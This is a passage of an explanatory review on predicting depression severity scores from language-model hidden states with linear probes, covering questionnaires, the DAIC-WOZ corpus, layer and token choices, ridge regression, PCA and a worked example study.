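# Reading depression severity from the hidden states of language models: probing methods and how to validate them

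## Depression scores, hidden states and probes

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. When the text is a person's account of their own life, the hidden states contain some information about how depressed that person is. Researchers extract this information with a probe, a small statistical model that predicts a depression score from the hidden states. They train the probe on text from people whose depression has already been scored by ordinary means, then test it by comparing its predictions for other people with those people's actual scores.

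The person being assessed is always the one who wrote or spoke the text. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this use of language models from having a model play a person with a given profile and from testing the psychological traits of the model itself. Each use needs its own evaluation standards, and a result about a model's supposed moods is not evidence about a patient's.

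### How clinicians and researchers score depression

The two common ways to score depression severity are a questionnaire that patients fill in about themselves and a rating by a trained clinician who interviews them.

The most important questionnaire here is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) validated on 6,000 patients in *The PHQ-9*. It has nine items, one for each symptom of major depression in the DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. The second item, for example, is "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". Respondents mark how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total ranges from 0 to 27. Totals of 0 to 4 count as minimal depression, 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. Kroenke and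 colleagues chose these boundaries partly because clinicians can remember them easily, and found that other boundaries gave much the same results.

The PHQ-8 omits the last item of the PHQ-9, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its total runs from 0 to 24. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) gives ethical reasons for leaving the item out. The usual screening threshold is 10 on both versions.

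| Scale | Who gives the score | Form |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Patient | 9 items, total 0 to 27 |
| PHQ-8 | Patient | 8 items, total 0 to 24 |
| Beck Depression Inventory (BDI) | Patient | 21 items |
| Zung Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS) | Patient | 20 items |
| Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression (HAM-D) | Clinician | Takes 15 to 30 minutes |
| Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) | Clinician | About half as long as the HAM-D |
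| Clinical Global Impression–Severity (CGI-S) | Clinician | One rating, from 1 (not at all ill) to 7 (among the most extremely ill patients) |

Self-report is easy to collect, but it depends on how people see themselves and what they are willing to disclose. In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, Onysk and Huys (2025) asked 704 people to describe their symptoms in writing and then complete the PHQ-9. Some described a symptom clearly and then scored it as absent, and others did the reverse.

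A clinician can follow up a vague answer, but the rating takes time and training, and clinicians' ratings differ. Trials of antidepressants often use the MADRS with a structured interview guide to make interviews more consistent, but *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) notes that ratings still vary with the clinician's expertise and judgment. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 77 notes on the CGI-S. Weighted kappa for each pair of psychiatrists was 0.77 to 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

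A probe trained on PHQ-9 scores therefore learns to predict a patient's own answers, while one trained on MADRS scores learns to predict a clinician's judgment of the patient. Both scores contain measurement error, which limits how closely any prediction can match them.

A severity score is also different from a diagnosis. The PHQ-9's diagnostic rule for major depression requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. Thoughts of death or self-harm count at any frequency. The clinician must then rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania. Two people can both score 10 when only one of them meets the symptom rule. The first marks "more than half the days" for five items, including low mood, and meets it. The second marks "nearly every day" for sleep, tiredness and appetite and "several days" for concentration,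 so only three symptoms are frequent enough to count.

In the PHQ-9 validation study, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients without knowing their scores. They diagnosed 41 with major depression, and 36 of those had scored 10 or more, which is why 10 works as a screening threshold. But 103 people scored that high in total. Of the other 67, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. When a study calls its participants "depressed" because they scored 10 or more, many of them would probably not be diagnosed with major depression.

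The scales also differ in which symptoms they count as part of depression. *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2016), by the psychologist Eiko Fried, compares seven common scales, which together cover 52 symptoms. Only 12% of the symptoms appear in all seven scales, and 40% appear in just one. Fried measured the overlap between each pair of scales with the Jaccard index, the number of symptoms the two scales share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.36. Hamilton's scale focuses more on physical symptoms and Beck's more on thoughts and feelings. *The heterogeneous nature of depression* (Medical Xpress, 2016) points out that studies will therefore enrol rather different people depending on which of the two they recruit with.

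*Depression*, an article from the British Psychological Society, cites an analysis that found 1,030 distinct symptom profiles among 3,703 depressed patients. A single total score hides nearly all of this variation. In *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, Fried, Flake and Robinaugh argue that the evidence for the validity and reliability of depression measures is also limited. This matters for probing because researchers judge the probe against the human score.

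### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector:

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ − 1) + update(t, ℓ)

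The vector h(t, ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ of the token at position t in the text. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

The update for a token also depends on the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. The word "bed" starts with the same vector in "I jumped out of bed" and "I can't get out of bed". A few layers later the two vectors differ, because each reflects the words before it. The hidden state at the end of a passage can therefore hold information about the whole passage.

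*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. The model has 62 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 5,376 numbers. The researchers recorded 63 vectors for every token, one from each layer plus the starting vector. A 12-token sentence produces 756 vectors, or about four million numbers, so anyone training a probe has to decide which vectors to keep.

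Suppose a participant writes, "I lie awake until four and then can't get out of bed." The researcher runs the sentence through the model and keeps the last token's hidden state at layer 21, which is a list of 5,376 numbers. (Zhu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead.) The probe multiplies each number by a weight it learned from other participants, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the weighted sum is 5.2 and the constant is 7, the predicted PHQ-9 total is 12.2. If the participant's actual total was 14, the prediction is 1.8 points too low. The numbers here are invented, but a real linear probe does the same arithmetic.

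Predicting depression scores usually takes more than one sentence of text. Onysk and Huys asked participants to answer eight open questions, based on the first eight PHQ-9 items, writing at least 30 words on each within 90 seconds. They ran each question and answer through a language model and took the hidden state at the token just after the answer. They then averaged the eight vectors into one per person and used a small network to predict the nine item scores from it. They trained the network on 70% of the participants, used 15% to choose its settings and kept the last 15% for the final test.

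### Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and sparse probes

A linear probe is a linear or logistic regression on hidden states. For a score, it has the form

predicted score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state and the weights w and the constant b come from the training data. For a yes-or-no label, such as a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more, logistic regression converts the same kind of sum into a probability. The language model stays unchanged throughout. This separates probing from fine-tuning, in which researchers adjust the language model as well. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, also map a hidden state to a PHQ-9 score with a linear layer, but because they trained the model for the task, their results show what a model can learn to compute and not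 what its hidden states held beforehand.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network could itself compute the answer from the hidden states. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the information was probably already in the hidden states in an accessible form.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts a hidden state into a list of features and rebuilds the hidden state from that list. The list is usually longer than the hidden state, but a penalty during training keeps most features at zero for any given text. Researchers hope each active feature stands for something a person could name, such as a mention of poor sleep, but they have to check this against the texts that activate it. An ordinary SAE learns its features without depression scores. Onysk and Huys used a supervised version, whose training also rewards accurate prediction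 of the PHQ-9 items.

A sparse probe uses only a few inputs, either SAE features or single neurons (the individual units of the network). A person can examine ten inputs one at a time, which is hardly possible with 5,376, but using fewer inputs may make the probe less accurate.

### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Many results in this field rely on one set of recordings, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), distributed by the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT). *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and Lucas, 2014) introduced the larger collection that it belongs to. Participants talk with Ellie, an animated interviewer who appears automated but is controlled by a person in another room, hence the "Wizard of Oz". USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database* describes 189 sessions lasting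 7 to 33 minutes, with an average of 16. Only academics and other non-profit researchers can obtain the data, because of the terms of the participants' consent.

The controller picks Ellie's lines from a fixed stock of 191, which range from general questions about sleep and lifestyle to sympathetic replies and requests to say more (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026, *When Consistency Becomes Bias*). The fixed stock keeps the interviews comparable, but it also means that models can use the interviewer's prompts alone as a shortcut to identify who is depressed. Each session comes with a transcript, an audio recording and measurements of the participant's face. Probing studies mostly use the transcript.

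The label is the participant's PHQ-8 total, and a second, binary label marks totals of 10 or more. "Depressed" in a DAIC-WOZ study therefore means a high score on a self-report questionnaire, not a clinician's diagnosis. In the training and development data, Valstar and colleagues found a mean total of 6.67 with a standard deviation of 5.75. They also calculated that predicting the mean for everyone, without using the interviews, gives a mean absolute error (the average distance between predicted and actual scores) of 4.74 points. A probe needs a lower error than this to show that the hidden states improve the prediction.

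The official DAIC-WOZ split assigns 107 interviews to training, 35 to development and 47 to testing. The development set is so small that one participant is nearly 3% of it. The files described in USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database* include scores for the training and development participants but not the test participants, so a team with only those files has to report its results on the 35 development interviews. A later extension, E-DAIC, uses a fully automatic interviewer and has 163 training, 56 development and 56 test interviews.

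### Why read hidden states when the model could be asked

Showing a language model the text and asking for a score can work very well, so the case for using a probe instead has to rest on something other than better agreement with experts. In the study of clinical notes, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a scoring guide and one note at a time. Its CGI-S ratings agreed with the average of the three psychiatrists at a kappa of 0.85, higher than the agreement between any two of the psychiatrists (though an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating). *The MADRS Pipeline* has several language models rate recorded interviews item by item, and its totals have a rank correlation of 0.867 with those of experts.

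Probing hidden states can take less computation than asking the model for scores. Onysk and Huys also tried asking, and to get nine PHQ-9 item scores from every written answer, they paired each of a participant's eight answers with each of the nine items, which makes 72 prompts per person. With a probe, the model processes only the eight answers, and one small calculation then yields all nine scores. Another probe, such as one for anxiety, can reuse the stored vectors with almost no extra computation. However, a probe must first be trained on several hundred people with known scores, while asking needs no such data. A single prompt that covers the whole questionnaire would also reduce the difference in computation.

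Another reason is that a probe gives a graded output. A model that answers in words tends to give a whole number or a category, and its categories can be unreliable. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) found that when a model was asked to sort social media posts into four levels of severity, its answers often failed to follow the order of the levels. Logistic regression on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, did best of the methods the paper compared, although its accuracy was only 58%. But graded scores do not require hidden states. Onysk and Huys had the model answer each item with a letter from A to D, took the probability it gave to each letter, and drew 50 answers from those probabilities. The average of those 50 answers is also a graded score.

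The reason most specific to hidden states is that researchers can inspect them. Zhu and colleagues regard a model's written output as an unreliable guide to what happens inside it. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4, compared with experts and patients, gave too little weight to suicidality in depression and too much to slowed or restless movement. With hidden states, researchers can look for the layer at which information about symptoms appears, or score mood and bodily symptoms separately, whatever the model would have answered. This requires access to the model's internals, which is possible with Gemma but not with a model such as GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's service.

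### Three claims that a probing study can make

Suppose a probe predicts PHQ-8 totals with an error well below 4.74 points. Researchers might conclude that depression scores can be predicted from hidden states, that the probe measures depression in particular, or that the language model represents depression and uses that representation. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

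To show that the score is predictable, researchers need to show that the probe's predictions are closer than simple guesses to held-out scores, which are human scores from people whose data played no part in fitting or choosing the probe. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a clinic deciding which patients to call first may not care why the predictions work, as long as they keep working for its own patients.

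Showing that the prediction is specific to depression is harder. Depressed people are often also anxious, tired or in pain, and a probe could reach a low error by detecting general unhappiness. Kroenke and colleagues raised a similar concern about questionnaires in 2001, writing that scales that add symptoms such as loneliness and anxiety to the DSM's nine may be worse at distinguishing depression from anxiety or general distress. To test for this, researchers need other measures from the same people, and texts in which depression appears without these other problems or the problems appear without depression. A larger sample of the same data will not help, because the probe would still confuse depression with general unhappiness.

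The claim that the model represents and uses depression severity, as a quantity distinct from neighbouring constructs, is about the language model rather than the patients. A probe can find information in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. One way is steering, in which they change the hidden state along a chosen direction while the model processes a text and see whether its output changes. Onysk and Huys used steering to push most of the model's questionnaire answers towards more or less severe symptoms. But such a result would not make the direction a good measure of depression in patients, because a model can rely heavily on an idea of depression that fits them badly. A probe that fails the steering test may also still predict PHQ-9 totals well enough to be useful.

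## Extracting hidden states and fitting a linear probe

To fit a linear probe, researchers need one vector and one depression score for each person. The vector depends on which text they run through the language model, which tokens and which layer they take hidden states from, and how they combine the vectors when a person has written several texts.

### Which text to use

The text should come from roughly the period that the score covers. *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2023) used messages that 94 clients of Talkspace, an online therapy company, sent to their therapists. The clients completed the PHQ-9 every week, and the researchers matched each score with the messages from the week before. *Evaluating Contextual Embeddings and their Extraction Layers for Depression Assessment* (Matero, Hung and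 Schwartz, 2021) matched text and scores more loosely. It used Facebook posts from 2009 to 2011, and its "degree of depression" was the average of some neuroticism questions from a personality test. A probe trained on the Facebook data is more likely to pick up a lasting tendency than symptoms from the last two weeks.

Very short texts contain little information about the writer, so Ren and colleagues dropped weeks with fewer than 30 tokens. Their model could process only 512 tokens at a time, so they cut longer weeks into pieces and gave every piece of a week the same score. Newer models accept much longer texts, but cutting a text still produces several examples from one person. These must all go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe can do well by recognising the person's style or circumstances.

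When participants answer set questions, researchers also have to decide whether to include the question in the model's input, since an answer such as "most nights, yes" means little without it. In *Objective quantification of mood states using large language models*, which preceded their study of 704 people, Onysk and Huys (2025) gave the model each question together with its answer. The example prompt in their appendix uses a chat format, which marks who is speaking, and puts the participant's answer where the model's own reply would go. Including the questions is riskier with interviews, because what the interviewer asks can reveal who is depressed.

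### Which token to read

Researchers usually take either the last token's hidden state or the mean over all tokens. In models that process text from left to right, such as GPT-2, Mistral and Gemma, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. But the model also uses that hidden state to predict the next token, so part of it concerns what comes next rather than the writer. A mean over tokens cancels out some of the information specific to single words, but it also includes early tokens, whose hidden states reflect only the first few words.

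BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, process text in both directions at once. They add a special token called CLS at the start, and researchers often use its hidden state to represent the whole text.

Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, compared these options on two sets of texts. In one, 120 US service workers wrote roughly 10,000 short essays on how they were feeling and rated their mood from negative to positive (valence) and their energy (arousal). In the other, 180 crowd workers wrote about news articles and had scores for empathy and personal distress. The researchers fitted ridge regressions, a kind of linear probe explained below, and tested them on people whose data had not been used in the fitting. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 when the two rise and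 fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relation.

They predicted both a score for each text and an average score for each person. The table gives the results for the per-person averages, averaged over the four outcomes. HaRT is a model from the same group that keeps a running vector for the author as it processes one text after another.

| Model | Single token | Correlation with single token | Correlation with mean over tokens |
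|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Last | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| BERT | CLS | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa | CLS | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| HaRT | Last | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The mean did better in all four models, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-2 and HaRT, the two that process text from left to right. The advantage was smaller for single texts. GPT-2's average correlation was 0.54 with the mean and 0.52 with the last token, and the last token was slightly better for empathy and distress. HaRT's running vector for the author, which the researchers had expected to work best, reached a correlation of only 0.38 for people.

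Soni and colleagues suggest that a single token loses details spread over the rest of the text, but add that they did not test this explanation. Their results may not apply to current models, since GPT-2 small has hidden states of only 768 numbers and was never trained to answer questions. Also, none of their four outcomes is a depression score. Still, their results are a good reason to try the mean before settling on the last token.

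HaRT also places a marker between texts. For single texts, the marker's hidden state gave an average correlation of 0.55, against 0.50 for the last ordinary token. The marker is the same for every writer, unlike the last word of a text. Chat formats have similar markers at the end of each turn, so researchers using a chat model could read the hidden state there instead of at the participant's last word.

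In earlier research, depressed people used words such as "I" and "me" more often than others. Counting these words did not work for the Talkspace messages that Ren and colleagues studied, so they averaged the hidden states of only "I", "me", "my", "myself" and "mine", which reflect how the client used each word. They took the hidden states from MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on mental health forums, and used the average to predict whether the client's PHQ-9 total was 10 or more.

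They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn person with a high total gets a higher prediction than one with a low total. Guessing gives 0.5. The CLS token reached 0.51 and the pronouns reached 0.64. When the researchers also trained the language model, the difference was no longer significant.

This does not show that pronouns are better than other words, because Ren and colleagues did not compare them with the mean over all tokens. CLS may simply be a weak choice when the model has had no training for the task. The test also used later weeks from clients whose earlier weeks were in the training data, so it does not show how well the method works for new people. Pronouns may also be less useful in a left-to-right model. In "I can't get out of bed", such a model computes the hidden state of "I" without information from the words after it.

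### From several texts to one vector

The simplest way to combine a person's texts is to compute a vector for each text and average the vectors. When Soni and colleagues predicted mood using GPT-2 and the mean over tokens, averaging over a two-week period raised the correlation with mood ratings from 0.60 for single essays to 0.77. The ratings were also averaged over that period, which removed some of the noise from the ratings as well as from the vectors.

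How researchers average hidden states affects how much each answer counts. If they average over all of a person's tokens, a 300-word answer counts ten times as much as a 30-word one. If they first compute one vector per answer and then average those vectors, both answers count equally.

Either way, the result no longer shows which answer contained what. Researchers can keep that information by joining the vectors end to end, but eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each give 32,768 numbers per person, which makes the shortage of people relative to numbers much worse. They can also put all the answers into one prompt, so that the hidden states for later answers reflect the earlier ones.

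### Which model and which layer

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests, which changes its hidden states. Onysk and Huys used Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a tuned version of Mistral-7B. A tuned model has the advantage that researchers can also prompt it for questionnaire answers and compare them with the probe's predictions. But Onysk and Huys did not test the base version on the same people, so their study cannot show which is better for probing.

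Researchers have given more attention to the choice of layer, and their results vary widely. Onysk and Huys got their best predictions from layer 17 of Mistral's 32. In Zhu and colleagues' study of symptoms, the signal peaked at layer 21 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on every layer of four models to separate posts about self-harm from other posts. They report a peak at 93 to 97% of depth, which in their results is the last layer or the one before it.

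| Study | Model | Hidden states used | Target | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | Mean over tokens | Depressive symptoms | 21 of 62 (34%) |
| Onysk and Huys | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | Last token of each answer, averaged | Factors of a depression questionnaire | 17 of 32 (53%) |
| Matero and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Mean over words | Neuroticism questions | 19 of 24 (79%) |
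| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Four models with 16 to 34 layers | Last token | Self-harm post or not | Last or next to last |

These studies differ in almost everything that could move the peak, so the table cannot show which difference is responsible. The targets also differ in kind, since some are properties of the text, such as whether a post is about self-harm, and others are properties of its writer, such as a questionnaire score.

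Layers near the peak can also perform so similarly that the exact layer means little. Matero and colleagues had far more data than most depression studies, with 17,599 people for training and 986 for testing. In cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly hold back part of the training data to compare settings, layer 19 had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.7257. Layer 15 ranked tenth, but its error was 0.7305, less than 1% higher. On the test set, layer 19 did not differ significantly from layer 23, the usual choice at the time. With a few hundred people, chance could easily decide which of several neighbouring layers performs best. Onysk and Huys also tested only every third layer, so the real peak could be at 16 or 18.

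Matero and colleagues also joined the vectors from several layers. This hardly changed the correlation on the test set, which was 0.553 with layer 19 alone and 0.554 with the best set of five layers. Both figures include a correction for measurement error in the questionnaire. The paper lists a clearly lower squared error for the five layers (0.7206 against 0.7439), but 0.7206 is also the cross-validation error for those layers, so it may be a copying mistake.

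The choice of token matters as well. Soni and colleagues compared the last two layers of their models and got similar results from both when they averaged over tokens. When they used a single token, the last layer was usually better, sometimes by a lot. With RoBERTa's CLS token, for example, the correlation for distress in single texts was 0.63 at the last layer and 0.42 at the second-to-last.

Even with the same model, posts and tokens, the peak layer can depend on the method. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained probes, but also subtracted the average hidden state of the control posts from that of the self-harm posts and measured how far apart the two groups lay along the resulting direction. In Llama 3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the groups were furthest apart at layer 14, but the probe kept improving until layer 27. A probe can combine weak signals from many dimensions, while the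 difference between two averages gives only one direction. Zhu and colleagues also built directions by averaging, which might be one reason their peak came so early.

For now, no layer is a safe default for predicting depression scores, so researchers have to choose one using only data from the training participants.

### Ridge regression

Once each person has a vector, ordinary linear regression fits the probe by choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors on the training data, but this fails when each vector contains more numbers than there are people.

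Suppose there are two training participants and each hidden state has only three numbers. Anna's is (1, 0, 2) and her score is 14. Ben's is (0, 1, 1) and his score is 3. The weights (14, 3, 0) and (4, −2, 5) both predict the two scores perfectly. But for a new person with the hidden state (1, 1, 1), the first set predicts 17 and the second predicts 7, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. If someone had swapped Anna's and Ben's scores by mistake, the weights (3, 14, 0) would have fitted the wrong scores perfectly too.

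The same thing happens with 283 people and 4,096 numbers each. A perfect fit has to satisfy 283 equations, one per person, and the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust. Unless some people's vectors are exact combinations of others', a solution exists for any list of scores, including random ones. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain any information about depression.

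Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·hᵢ)² + α(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

where yᵢ is the score of person i, hᵢ is that person's vector, and d is how many numbers the vector contains. The researcher sets α, the strength of the penalty. In the example, the squares of the weights (14, 3, 0) add up to 205 and those of (4, −2, 5) to 45, so ridge regression prefers the second set. It spreads the prediction over many small weights instead of relying on a few large ones.

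The minimum has an exact formula. Let X be the table of training vectors, with one row per person and the average of each column subtracted, and let y be the list of scores with their average subtracted. Then

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The constant b is the average training score minus the weighted sum for the average training vector. Without the penalty, the formula would need the inverse of XᵀX. With 283 people, that matrix has 4,096 rows and columns but a rank of at most 282, so it has no inverse. Adding any positive α to the diagonal gives it one, and the weights are then unique.

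An equivalent formula is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹ y

Here the matrix to invert has only one row and one column per person, so fitting a ridge probe takes very little time even when the hidden states are long. The weights are always a combination of the training participants' vectors.

A stronger penalty makes the weights smaller and pulls every prediction towards the average training score. The probe tends to predict scores that are too low for severely depressed people and too high for people with no symptoms. The mean absolute error usually reveals this, but a correlation does not, because it stays the same when all predictions shrink towards the average by the same proportion.

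Researchers choose α by cross-validation on the training data, usually from a wide range. Soni and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000,000.

The right value for the penalty depends on the scale of the hidden states. If one dimension has values a hundred times larger than another, it needs a weight only a hundredth of the size to have the same effect, so the penalty barely affects it. Standardising removes this difference by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The researcher should calculate both figures from the training participants and apply them unchanged to the test participants. However, standardising also puts dimensions that hardly vary, and may contain mostly noise, on the same scale as the others.

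Scale can also affect comparisons between layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so hidden-state values tend to grow with depth. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained their probes (logistic regressions with the same kind of penalty) on unnormalised hidden states and used one penalty setting for every layer. The penalty may therefore have been effectively weaker at later layers, which could explain part of the difference between early and late layers in their results.

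### Reducing the number of dimensions

Another way to handle too many dimensions is to shorten the vectors before fitting the probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the training vectors differ most, then the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to it, and so on. The researcher keeps the first k directions, called components, and describes each person by their position along them. For example, keeping 64 components reduces a vector of 4,096 numbers to 64 numbers.

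PCA does not use the depression scores, so researchers can also fit it on texts from people who never completed a questionnaire, which helps when scores are scarce. But PCA keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and these could reflect topic or writing style. If depression accounts for only a small part of the variation between texts, PCA may discard the information about it.

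In *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021) tested how many dimensions such predictions need. Their seven tasks included predicting age, gender and personality from Facebook posts. Two concerned mental health: predicting a rating of children's behaviour from essays they wrote at age 11, and predicting Reddit users' level of suicide risk. The researchers averaged RoBERTa's hidden states over each person's texts, reduced the 768 dimensions to between 16 and 512, and fitted penalised regressions on samples of different sizes.

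For each sample size, they looked for the smallest number of dimensions that did about as well as the best. The table shows their results for the two mental health tasks.

| Training participants | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 200 | 45 |
| 500 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 64 |

Reducing the original 768 dimensions to 64 gave results comparable to the best on most of the seven tasks, but predicting age and gender needed all 768 when there were 500 or more people in the data. PCA was the most reliable of the reduction methods that Ganesan and colleagues compared, especially when there was little data.

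The exact numbers may not apply to newer models, whose hidden states are five to seven times as long, or to depression severity, which neither mental health task measured. The more general finding is that the useful number of dimensions grows with the number of people.

PCA and ridge regression do similar things. Ridge regression shrinks the weight on each component by the factor

s² / (s² + α)

where s² is the sum of the training participants' squared positions along that component, measured from their average. With α = 100, a component with s² = 900 keeps 90% of its unpenalised weight, and one with s² = 10 keeps 9%. PCA makes the same kind of choice all at once: it keeps the first k components in full and gives the rest no weight at all. Many researchers use both, first PCA and then ridge regression on the components that remain.

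### An example: predicting questionnaire factors from written answers

Onysk and Huys's study of 422 people illustrates these steps. They recruited 148 people from the general population through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and another 274 who reported depression, most of whom said they had a diagnosis. Each person answered one broad question about their wellbeing, three narrower ones, and eight that matched the first eight PHQ-9 items. They then completed the PHQ-9, an anxiety questionnaire and the Zung Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS).

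The main targets were four scores from the SDS. Onysk and Huys calculated them by factor analysis, which uses a few underlying quantities to explain why people's answers to certain items are correlated. The factor they named "Depression: Hopelessness & Apathy" covers items such as hope for the future, feeling needed and still enjoying things. "Somatic & Emotional Distress" covers items such as crying, poor sleep, tiredness and suicidal thoughts. The other two factors, one for thinking and one for appetite and weight, are less clearly defined because they have only two main items each.

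After leaving out people with missing or very short answers, the researchers put 283 participants in the training set and 97 in the test set. They then went through the following steps:

1. They ran every question and answer through Mistral-7B-OpenOrca and took the last token's hidden state at every third layer.
2. They averaged these over all of a person's answers, which gave one vector per person and layer.
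3. They fitted PCA on the training participants and kept 221 components, enough to preserve 95% of the variation.
4. They fitted ridge regressions from the components to the four factor scores, and used cross-validation within the training set to choose the layer (17) and the penalty (3.36).
5. They predicted the factor scores of the 97 test participants.

| SDS factor | Correlation in the test set |
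|---|---|
| Somatic & Emotional Distress | 0.690 |
| Depression: Hopelessness & Apathy | 0.590 |
| Cognitive Functioning | 0.468 |
| Appetite & Weight Changes | 0.402 |

The probe clearly predicts something, since chance alone would rarely produce correlations this high in 97 people. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.59, and about 0.57 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.69. These intervals overlap, so the probe may not be better at predicting distress than hopelessness.

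Keeping 221 components meant that PCA removed little, because the vectors of 283 people can differ along at most 282 directions. Preventing overfitting therefore depended mostly on the ridge penalty. Ganesan and colleagues' results suggest that about 45 to 64 components might have been enough, though those results come from a different model and different tasks.

When Onysk and Huys applied the same probe to each answer separately, none gave a correlation above 0.42. This suggests that combining answers helps, although the comparison favours the average because the probe was trained on averages. The links between answers and factors made some sense. For example, the answer about self-worth was significantly related to the hopelessness factor, and the answers about concentration and restlessness were associated with distress.

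They then tried to predict the last PHQ-9 item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, which none of the open questions asked about directly. This time they put the eight specific questions and answers into the prompt one after another, averaged the resulting hidden states and fitted a new ridge regression. The correlation in the test set was 0.499. When they instead predicted the item from the person's scores on the other eight PHQ-9 items, without any text, the correlation was 0.595.

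With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that the thousands of numbers in a hidden state contain more information about suicidal thoughts than the eight questionnaire answers do. Onysk and Huys argue that hidden states are richer than item scores and that researchers could also use them to generate or steer text. They add that some people whom the probe wrongly rated as suicidal may have been unwilling to admit such thoughts on the questionnaire. This is possible, but testing it would require other information about them, such as a clinical interview. Researchers could test whether the hidden states add anything by comparing a regression on both the hidden states and the eight item scores with one on the item scores alone.

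The separation between training and test data was also incomplete. Onysk and Huys fitted PCA and the ridge regression on the training participants only, but they fitted the factor analysis on everyone's SDS answers. The 97 test participants therefore helped define the scores that the probe was fitted to predict. The effect is probably small, because the factor analysis used no text or hidden states and most of its data came from training participants. They could easily have avoided the problem by fitting the factor analysis on the training participants and using the result to calculate factor scores for the others.

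The wording of the open questions matters more for interpreting the correlations. Onysk and Huys derived the questions from the PHQ-9, and much of their content also appears in the SDS. For example, one open question asks whether the person has had trouble falling or staying asleep, and an SDS item reads "I have trouble sleeping at night". Participants in effect wrote out answers to much of a depression questionnaire shortly before ticking boxes on similar ones. A probe can do well on such texts by picking up how strongly people say they have each symptom. The correlations may be much lower for therapy messages, interviews or social media posts, where people may not mention their symptoms.

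## Building symptom directions from example texts

Training a ridge probe requires a depression score for everyone in the training data. Researchers without scores can collect texts about a symptom, average the texts' hidden states and use the average as the direction for that symptom. They score a new text by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. A few dozen sentences may be enough, but the direction depends on which sentences the researchers choose.

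### Averages and differences

The method comes from research on word vectors. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used GloVe, which gives every word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear with. To order animals by size, they subtracted the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge" and averaged the differences. They then projected each animal's vector h onto the resulting direction d:

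score = h·d / |d|

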